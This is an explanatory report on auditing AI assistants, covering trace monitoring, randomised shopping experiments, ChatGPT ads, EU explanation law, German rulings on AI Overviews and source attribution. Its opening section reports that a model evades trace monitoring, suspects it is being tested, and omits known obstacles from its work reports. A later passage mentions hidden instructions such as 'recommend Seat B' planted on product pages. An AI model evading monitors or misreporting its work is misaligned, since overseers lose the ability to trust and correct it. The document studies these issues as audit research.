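OpenAI's monitors check both Astra's actions and its reasoning traces whenever it uses tools. The monitoring works well for destructive acts, because a deleted database is evidence whatever the trace contains, but less well for advice, because a biased recommendation can look the same as a sound one.

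### GPT-6.2 Astra

The next version did not reverse the decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It also showed more signs of suspecting that it was being tested. Its results on most alignment tests were similar, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work.

AISI also used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra for violations in a security simulation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when AISI added the full trace.

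The test compared the monitor's performance with and without the trace, and adding the trace made detection worse. The monitor may have accepted GPT-6 Astra's stated reasons, much as people in the experiments on explanations accepted wrong answers more readily after reading a trace. But in its account, OpenAI does not explain the result or give the number of records. The miss rates also don't show whether the monitor raised fewer false alarms when it had the trace.

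AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces, so AISI could not check whether another company's model would have missed as many violations. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

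## Shopping recommendations tested by randomised changes

A counterfactual test works no matter how little reasoning a model writes down or reveals. An outsider with black-box access can test shopping recommendations this way by randomly changing the list of products and recording what the model chooses.

### A shop with shuffled shelves

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test AI shopping recommendations. Its results page shows eight products in two rows of four, copied from Amazon listings in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The model gets a screenshot of the page and is told to pick something that would suit a typical person. It must explain its reasoning and then put one product in the basket.

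The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories. In each version, their software shuffled the products and gave some of them a "Sponsored" label, an "Overall Pick" label (an endorsement from the shop) or a warning that only a few were left. It also changed every product's price, rating and number of reviews by random amounts.

In a real shop, good products tend to appear near the top of the page and collect endorsements, so we can't use sales records to separate the effect of quality from the effect of position. The mock shop randomises positions, so a good product is as likely to be at the bottom as at the top. If the model still chooses products from the top row more often, their position is the cause.

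To measure several effects at once, Allouah and colleagues fitted a *conditional logit*, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives each product on the page a score:

U = position effect + label effects + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The probability that the model chooses product j depends on how its score compares with the other scores:

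P(j) = exp(U of j) / sum of exp(U) over all eight products

The fitting procedure finds the effects that best match the recorded choices. An effect of size b multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by exp(b). For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" label has an effect of −0.248, which multiplies the odds by 0.78. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The label lowers the odds to 0.087, a chance of 8.0%.

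### Position, labels and price

The table shows the same calculation for other changes. Each figure is the chance that the model chooses a product with the change, if it would choose that product 10% of the time without it.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
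| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. Based on the fitted effects, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and Claude about 12%. A seller therefore can't buy one position that is best for all assistants.

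Each effect can also be expressed as the price increase that would cancel it. Moving a listing up to the top row offsets a price increase of 113% for Claude (exp(1.224/1.623) − 1), 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. The larger figures are less certain because they assume the formula holds at prices the experiment rarely tried. The random price changes were mostly smaller than a third, and only about one listing in a hundred had its price doubled.

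The "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. Advertising may still work on them, because an advertiser usually gets a better position along with the label. With Claude or GPT-4.1, the gain from the top row would far outweigh the loss from the label.

Search assistants often receive text instead of a screenshot, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain list of products. Labels had more influence in the text version. "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model, while "Sponsored" lowered it from 10% to 1.8% for GPT-4.1. Position still mattered, although Gemini now favoured the third product on the list.

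Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. Telling them that the user was price-sensitive almost eliminated the influence of the "Overall Pick" label on Claude and GPT-4.1. A parent who states a clear priority may therefore get a recommendation that depends less on the shop's labels.

Sellers can also influence the models' choices by rewording product titles. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category without inventing any features. This significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the cases. A desk pad whose new title began with its size and material gained 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, but only about 5 with Claude and 2 with Gemini.

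### When the model changes

While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their results, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had chosen products from the bottom row slightly more often, but the official release clearly favoured the top row. The most frequently chosen office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points, although the products had not changed.

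A model can change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran the main experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude and GPT-4.1 behaved almost the same both times, but Gemini's top-row effect rose from 0.344 to 0.659. An audit therefore needs to record the test date as well as the model's name.

These results are also too old to describe GPT-6 Astra or the models now in Google's AI Mode. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) report a larger audit of 113,472 trials on seven models, but their reference model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Their main contribution is a better way to measure influence. They show a model two equivalent products, add a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time.

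The price premium needed to cancel a phrasing's effect shows differences that a simple count of choices does not. Six of the tested sentences or phrasings each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the premium needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Buecheler and colleagues also found that models chose the first option too often, and they explain how a tester can miss this. If a model always picks the first product and the tester alternates the order, the model chooses each product half the time and appears indifferent between them. The tester therefore has to check the results for each order separately.

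A more recent paper, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning effort. Allouah and colleagues had tested models without reasoning, partly because reasoning makes assistants slow. Their results may therefore overstate the effect of position for an assistant that reasons at length, but be more realistic for a fast, cheap one.

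The same method can test other causes. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) uses matched comparisons that control for position to study whether agents favour items because of their source.

### Two identical car seats

In the simplest version of the test, the tester writes listings for two child car seats, A and B, with the same price, rating and crash-test results, under invented brand names so that the model can't know either from its training. The tester then asks for a recommendation many times, starting a new conversation each time and listing Seat A first in half of them. Any difference in the recommendations between the two orders, beyond chance, is an effect of position.

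The number of runs depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the assistant chooses Seat A 55% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.10² ≈ 389

The tester needs about 390 runs for each order, or 780 in total. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when position has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point difference. With only 100 runs per order, the difference would have to be about 20 points for the test to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. A five-point difference would take almost 1,600 runs per order, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

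Two listings are also a narrow sample. The assistant might treat another pair differently, perhaps because one invented name sounds safer. Buecheler and colleagues used six pairs in each of two product categories and put each sentence on each product in a pair equally often. They warn that using only six pairs may make their results look more precise than they are.

The tester can then compare the measured effect with the reasons the assistant gives. If the explanations praise the side-impact result of whichever seat comes first, they are unfaithful, because both listings contain the same result and it therefore can't account for the ten points.

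Allouah and colleagues found similar explanations when they showed models eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or better rated. Claude Sonnet 4 missed a rating advantage of 0.1 in 28.7% of trials. Some models treated all the products as the same. Others noticed the better one but rejected it without giving a reason, or dismissed its price as a display error. The researchers do not list position among the reasons the models gave.

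Preferring the first of two identical seats does no harm in itself, since the assistant has to choose one, but it matters if the assistant still prefers the first seat even when that seat is less safe. To measure how much worse the first seat can be before the preference disappears, the tester can adapt Buecheler and colleagues' method by lowering its crash-test score step by step until the assistant chooses it only half the time. A large drop would mean that position is affecting safety advice.

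### Advertising in ChatGPT

It is harder to test whether someone paid for the recommendation, which is the parent's main suspicion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October 2026 that ads were available in 89 countries, that over 100,000 advertisers had used them, and that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

The ads appear below the answer, and OpenAI matches them to the conversation and, if the user allows it, to other information from their use of ChatGPT. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that when several ads were eligible, OpenAI would show the most relevant one first. By October 2026, the company was describing an ad auction. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the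 auction.

The conversation therefore influences the ads, and OpenAI denies only the reverse. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it calls the ads' lack of influence "answer independence" and says that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". The second claim is broader, because it also implies that OpenAI's own income does not affect what ChatGPT recommends.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), human shoppers chose an eBook using either a chat assistant or an ordinary search page, and the researchers randomly selected which books were sponsored. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarises the two experiments with 2,012 participants, an assistant that actively persuaded people sold far more sponsored books than traditional search placement did. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books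 were no better on average than the others. Participants were not significantly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so the harm to them is unclear. The experiments show that an assistant can persuade people to choose sponsored products, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT does so.

### Could an outsider test the claim?

An outsider could test whether having ads on an account affects its answers. Users of the free plan can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages, so a tester could set up new free accounts, turn off ads on a random half, and ask all of them the same product questions. If ads do affect answers, advertised products should appear more often in the answers on accounts with ads. Comparing free and paid accounts would be a much weaker test, because the paid accounts may use a different model.

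But turning off ads might not remove the influence. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to favour advertisers, both groups would receive the same biased answers.

In a second design, a seller working with researchers could buy ads in randomly chosen weeks while the researchers recorded how often ChatGPT recommended the seller's product. This would test more directly the parent's suspicion that payment buys a recommendation. It could miss a favour that OpenAI granted only to its largest customers, or one that lasted after the ads stopped. Ads might also lead more people to write about the product online, which could change ChatGPT's answers through its web searches without any favouritism. The same design would work for Google, which began showing ads in AI Overviews in 2024.

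Neither test could prove that ads have no effect. If the tester made 390 runs in each group and found no difference, the margin of error would still be about 7 percentage points in either direction. Such a test would miss a bias of 2 points, which could be worth a great deal to an advertiser across a billion weekly users. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records could look for much smaller effects.

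### Testing a live assistant

The researchers controlled everything the model saw in the mock shop, whereas in the ChatGPT app a user's history and location may also affect the answer. A tester could also mistake the effect of a system update for an effect of the wording, as with Google's AI Mode. Asking the two versions of a question in random order spreads the effect of an update over both groups, but the result is an average over the system before and after the update.

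New accounts without stored memories reduce the effect of personalisation, but few real users have such accounts. A consumer group could instead have 80 volunteers each ask the question ten times from their own accounts, randomising the order of the seats for every volunteer. Their personal histories would then affect both orders equally. The group could also see whether position mattered more for some people than for others, though ten runs are far too few to measure the effect for any one person.

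Volunteers may also be needed for legal reasons. A company's terms of service may forbid automated use of its consumer app, and the company can close accounts it suspects of breaking this rule. The developer connection is designed for automated requests, but the ads appear in the app. Doing 780 runs by hand would take 26 hours at two minutes each.

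## The right to an explanation: the EU credit-scoring ruling and what followed

A parent who suspects that a payment influenced a recommendation can run tests, but can't force the company to explain the recommendation. In the European Union, people refused a loan or a phone contract by an automated system can sometimes require an explanation. The leading case on what that explanation must contain began with a contract worth €10 a month.

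### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain how it had used her data. The company went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

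The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, and the City of Vienna had to enforce it. The city decided that the company had done enough, although the company had sent CK nothing new.

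CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court asked an expert what information she would need. The expert said CK would need the data used, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores that the same formula had produced over twelve months. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this information EU law required the company to disclose.

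### The procedure actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be short, clear and easy to obtain, because the right's main purpose is to let the person contest the decision.

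Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard on its own, because most people could not understand either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it does not explain why a customer with apparently very good credit was refused. The CJEU held that the company must explain how the real assessment came to differ from the result it had given CK.

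The words "actually applied" bring the legal standard close to requiring a faithful explanation. A convincing description of some other calculation would not meet it. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The judges did not require that, and they did not adopt the expert's list. They confirmed that she can check whether the data about her are correct, which is a separate right.

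They did suggest a simpler kind of explanation. A national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Suppose a lender uses this formula and accepts anyone who scores at least 50:

score = 40 + 5 × years at current address + 15 for a permanent job − 15 for a postcode on the lender's list

An applicant who has lived at a listed postcode for two years and has no permanent job scores 40 + 10 − 15 = 35. The lender can tell her that she would have been accepted if she had a permanent job. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but it reveals almost nothing about the formula.

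Three more years at the same address or a different postcode would also have been enough. A lender that mentions only the job gives a true explanation but leaves out the factor she would be most likely to challenge. The judgment offers some protection against this, because the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A careful explanation would therefore list every factor and show how changing each one would have affected the result.

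### Trade secrets

The company cannot decide alone that a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation. If it believes the information is protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests in each case and can order full or partial disclosure. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access that would reveal a business secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

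AI companies also give commercial reasons for hiding reasoning traces. The judgment does not mention these, but the same procedure would work for traces too, because a judge or official can read a trace in confidence without helping a competitor copy the model.

### If a reasoning model had refused her

Suppose the phone operator had given CK's file to a reasoning model and followed its answer. The model's raw trace would be a poor explanation even if CK could get it. It might run to thousands of words, much like the step-by-step account that the judges rejected, and it might omit what changed the answer. If the operator used a recent Claude model or one of OpenAI's hosted models, it would not have a readable trace to give her.

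A reasoning summary is short and readable, but the operator could not check it against the trace. If the summary gave insufficient income as the reason for CK's result when the real reason was her postcode, it would not describe the principles actually applied. The operator might pass it on in good faith and still break the law.

A counterfactual statement fits the judgment best. The operator controls the file, so it can change one item, run the model again and report the result without seeing the trace. The statement also covers influences the model learned in training. If the model had learned a bias against certain postcodes from old lending records, changing the postcode would reveal its effect.

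Unlike a formula, a reasoning model may give different results for the same file. Suppose it refuses CK in 60 of 100 runs. An operator that changes an irrelevant detail and runs the model once has a 40% chance of seeing it accept her, and could wrongly conclude that the detail mattered. If the operator tried three irrelevant changes once each, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The operator therefore needs to run the model many times for each change, and its explanation should give rates, for example that a permanent job would have reduced refusals from 60% to 20%.

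It should also tell her that the model would have accepted the same application 40% of the time, which may be her best ground for contesting the decision. No court appears to have decided whether an acceptance rate counts as an explanation of a single refusal, and the example in the judgment assumes that the same data leads to the same result.

Reruns have practical limits too. If a model read a year of bank statements in which a job appeared on dozens of lines, the operator would have to change every line consistently. The operator would also have to run the tests before the developer withdrew that version of the model.

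### Decisions outside the ruling

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of a person's data and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the court had ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or rejects a customer. Dun & Bradstreet therefore could not avoid the duty to explain by saying that the phone operator made the decision.

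The parent's car-seat recommendation is outside the rule because the parent makes the decision and the assistant's advice has no legal effect. A search summary is usually outside it for the same reason. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a summary describes a person and someone else acts on it. If an employer rejected applicants because of AI Overviews about them, a lawyer could argue that the employer had drawn strongly on the summaries. But the 2023 ruling concerned numerical scores, and an employer who had also read other material could reply that a person made the decision.

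Companies have no such right at all, because the GDPR protects only human beings.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for credit scoring and for selecting job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisation using them (the deployer) can interpret their output and use it properly. A bank that buys a scoring system should therefore receive instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and any features that help explain its results.

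Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision has the right to ask the deployer to explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. Where another EU law already gives the same right, that law applies instead.

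Neither article is of much use yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. General shopping advice and search summaries are not in that category, so neither article helps the parent.

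The duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, were not postponed, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers, demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers go well beyond those of any outside auditor, but the Commission can use them only to check compliance or investigate serious risks, not to find out for a customer why an assistant preferred Seat A.

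### Reporting that a model is harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra raised the question of whether a developer must tell a regulator when its models' traces become less informative. The EU addresses this in its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to Constantin, the code turns that request into a filing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

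The code's safety chapter asks signatories to give the AI Office information that bears on how well their safeguards work, and its example is a chain of thought that is less legible to humans. This is narrower than a general duty to report monitorability. Astra's more compressed reasoning fits the example well. Its shorter traces and greater control over them fit only the general category, though a developer that relies on trace monitoring would struggle to argue that they are irrelevant.

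The full filings go to the AI Office, not the public. Outsiders know about Astra's monitorability mainly from the system card OpenAI chose to publish. A developer that published less could still satisfy the code while leaving users and independent researchers uninformed.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Courts can also hold a company responsible for an answer without asking how its system produced it. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a German publishing house and the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changed its name. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

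The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). German law normally treats a search engine as an intermediary that must act only after someone reports an obvious violation on a linked page. The judges held that an overview is different because it is Google's own statement. Google's AI had written it in its own words, organised it under its own headings and added claims that none of the linked pages contained.

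Google argued that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement by further research does not usually free its author from liability. They compared the overview's readers with people who read only a newspaper's front page, and added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They also said that Google itself could have compared the overview with its sources.

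The judges had to answer only the first two of the four questions, whether the answer was correct and whether the cited pages supported it. A sworn statement persuaded them that the publisher had no connection with the company in the warning, and anyone could read the linked pages. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and it could not. No one had to establish whether Google's software had retrieved the wrong page or the model had confused two companies. The judges did infer that one false claim came from the law firm's article, because the overview linked to it and the content matched. That inference is a guess by the standard of a counterfactual test, but the result did not depend on it.

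The publisher benefited because none of the linked pages made the accusation. If one had, Google could have argued more convincingly that it was only passing on someone else's words. By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed, and newer versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges still saw a risk of repetition because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

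The judges did not grant everything the publishers asked for. They refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because the publishers had not shown it to be false. They also refused to ban another accusation, which appeared nowhere in the overviews. The GDPR did not help the publishers because they are companies, and the judges found that the AI Act allowed them at most to complain to a regulator.

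The Munich ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It is based on a lower standard of proof than a full trial, and other courts need not follow it. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the injunction as in force. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that Google could in principle be liable for false overviews, but dismissed the claim before it on the facts. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that a Berlin court also ruled on AI search results only days after the Munich court. The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich judgment with a second German decision and found that the two take different approaches but share the principle that a provider is liable for output that people understand as the provider's own statement.

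Liability of this kind gives companies a reason to check their answers, which a right to an explanation does not do directly. But it only works if the person whom a false or damaging statement is about notices it and can afford to sue. No one would have a legal claim over a recommendation for Seat A that contained only true statements, even if the system made it because Seat A was first on the page.

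### The UK's rules for Google

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has required Google to give publishers more control over how AI Overviews use their websites. It did so through a conduct requirement, a binding rule for one powerful company. According to PPC Land, Google began testing a switch in June 2026 that lets website owners exclude their sites from AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features. The switch covers the whole site and takes one or two days to work. Sites are included unless the owner opts out, and opting out does not stop Google from training models on the site. Controls for individual pages are due by 3 March 2027.

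The requirement also obliges Google to tell publishers how many clicks they get from its AI features. The reports Google introduced in June 2026 count how often a site appeared in those features but do not list the clicks from them separately. Even complete figures would show the publisher of the parenting site only that a link to its review was on the screen and that someone followed it, not whether the review had changed an answer.

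A publisher could learn more by using the switch to exclude its site in some weeks and not in others, then checking whether Google's answers changed, though it would lose whatever visitors the overviews send.

### What auditors are offered

None of these rules gives an independent auditor a general right to examine a commercial model. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for an investigation, and the Commission can appoint experts. University researchers and consumer groups mostly have the same black-box access as anyone with an account.

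Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send a system questions and see its answers. Testers with only this black-box access may miss failures they don't think to look for, and they can't trace the ones they find to a cause inside the model. They may also have to rely on the system's own explanations of its behavior. The paper compares black-box access with *white-box access*, which includes the model's weights and activations, and *outside-the-box access*, which includes material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

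| Access | What an auditor of a lender's model could do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Change the postcode in many applications and count the refusals |
| White-box | Look for the internal activity through which the postcode affects the answer, or retrain the model to see what it has learned |
| Outside-the-box | Read the lender's instructions and check whether the training data contained biased decisions |

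The argument for white-box access is strongest when the auditor does not know what to look for. Black-box tests are good at measuring the effect of a factor someone already suspects, as the shopping experiments did with position and labels, but an auditor who did not think to vary the postcode would miss its effect. White-box access does not guarantee an explanation either, because researchers understand only part of what the activations represent.

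Companies object that deeper access could lead to leaks of their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted connection or on the company's premises, with contractual penalties for disclosure. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets similarly has someone outside the company see the material in confidence.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed an accord at the White House that includes an external auditor for each company. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to "self-police", and no one can enforce it in court.

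Unlike any outsider, an evaluator inside the company could in principle read traces, compare them with their summaries and rerun a question with one page removed. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides whom to admit and what they may see. Such conditions can limit the work. OpenAI, for example, temporarily restricted how the UK's AI Security Institute could process full traces. The September promises were also prompted by concern about the dangers of very capable models, so embedded evaluators may spend little time on why an assistant recommends one car seat over another.

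## Finding which sources an answer used by removing them

An evaluator inside an AI company could rerun a question with one page removed. But an answer may draw on dozens of pages, and deleting them one at a time is slow and can mislead. Since 2024, researchers have developed better ways to choose what to delete and to score each page from the results.

These scores measure whether a source affected the answer, which a check of citations can't do. The audits of Google's overviews tested whether the cited pages supported the claims, but a page can change an answer without supporting anything in it. If an assistant misreads the magazine's table and gives Seat A the wrong crash-test score, it has used the magazine to make a claim that the magazine contradicts.

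### Citations that follow the words

Some systems write an answer first and then look for pages that match it. Others retrieve pages first but add citations only after writing the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that neither kind of citation can show where the answer came from, because the answer was written before the citation was chosen. They tested a model that writes its answer and citations together, since it might do better.

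The model was Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to cite documents. It received real questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the largest penguin, added only that phrase to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about which penguin is the largest, so a model that cites the altered document for it has probably just matched the words.

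| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document it had not cited | 57% |
| Document it had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalisation* for cases where a model answers from its training and then finds a document that fits. They report in their abstract that this happens in up to 57% of citations, but that is the rate for one kind of altered document, not for the model's ordinary citations. These documents were already relevant to the question, so citing them is less odd than citing a random page. The researchers also inferred from the citations that the model settled on its answer first, rather than observing it directly, and they acknowledge that the added text may have changed how the model produced its answer.

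The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a page, at least in this one model from 2024. Finding out whether the answer depended on the page requires removing it.

### ContextCite

The best-known method for this is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed at MIT. It starts from an answer that the model has already written. Software splits the retrieved text into sources, usually single sentences, and deletes each one with a probability of one half. It then computes how likely the model would be to write the same answer from what is left. After repeating this with different random deletions, it fits a simple formula to the results:

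logit f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sources, and v_j is 1 if the software kept source j in the input and 0 if it deleted it. The probability of the original answer after those deletions is f(v). The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a probability p between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The constant b estimates the logit of the answer's probability when every source is deleted, and w_j is the score of source j. A score of 2 means that keeping the source multiplies the odds of the answer by about 7.4 (e²).

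The software chooses b and the scores to minimise

average of (logit f(v) − b − w₁v₁ − … − w_d v_d)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The first part is the error of the formula's predictions. The second part, whose strength λ the tester sets, penalises large scores and reduces most scores to exactly zero. This technique, called LASSO, works well here because most statements depend on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of deletions low. In one example, 32 deletions were enough to score 98 sentences and show that two of those sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows with k × ln(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. If k stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles the number of deletions.

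ContextCite calculates this probability directly from the model instead of counting answers over many runs, so each deletion requires running the text through the model only once. But it measures the probability of the answer's exact wording, and a page could change how the assistant describes Seat A without affecting which seat it chooses.

### Accuracy and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open-weight models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news articles. They measured how much the probability of the answer fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative in the main tests. One alternative chose the sentences most similar in meaning to the answer, which is roughly what a reader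 does when looking for the source of a claim.

They also hid instructions in articles to manipulate the model's response, much as a seller might hide "recommend Seat B" on a product page. They claim in the main text that ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But in the detailed results, the rates were 90%, 85% and about 99% for three kinds of attack, and the first two figures come from only about 20 cases each.

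Scoring an answer with 32 deletions takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it. The model can process the deletions at the same time, and the same set can score every sentence of the answer, so a company could offer the scores only to users who ask for them.

ContextCite can give a page a score near zero even though the page fully supports a claim. This can look wrong, but the score is correct if the model knew the fact from training. A real problem is that deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If a review says "Seat B is heavier. It failed the side-impact test" and the software deletes the first sentence, "it" may seem to refer to Seat A.

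Recommendations are also hard to trace to sources because they usually follow from something the assistant has just written. Suppose it writes, "Seat A did better in side impacts. It is the safer choice." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so the model can still produce the second with every page deleted. The tester would have to score both sentences together.

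### Two pages with the same fact

Suppose the magazine and the parenting site both report the same crash test. The probability that the assistant recommends Seat A is 0.9 if it has either page or both, and 0.2 if it has neither. Removing one page gives:

0.9 − 0.9 = 0

By this test, neither page is a used source. Removing both gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the pair matters a great deal.

*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of how to divide the gains of cooperation, deal with this by adding the pages one at a time. A page's value is how much adding it raises the probability, averaged over all possible orders. Adding the magazine first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, but adding it second has no effect.

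(0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35

The parenting site also gets 0.35, and the two values add up to the full 0.7. But no deletion changes the probability by 0.35. Removing either page alone changes it by 0, and removing both changes it by 0.7.

ContextCite credits both pages too, because some of its random deletions remove both at once. If we fit its formula to the four possible combinations and ignore the penalty, each page scores 1.79. The formula then predicts probabilities of 0.38 with neither page, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both, instead of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so it wrongly predicts that losing one page would lower the probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this weakness and suggest setting aside a few deletions to test the formula's predictions before trusting its scores.

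The error grows with the number of copies. If ten pages reported the crash test, each would have a Shapley value of 0.07. Random deletions would remove all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so a test with 32 deletions would almost certainly give each page a score of zero.

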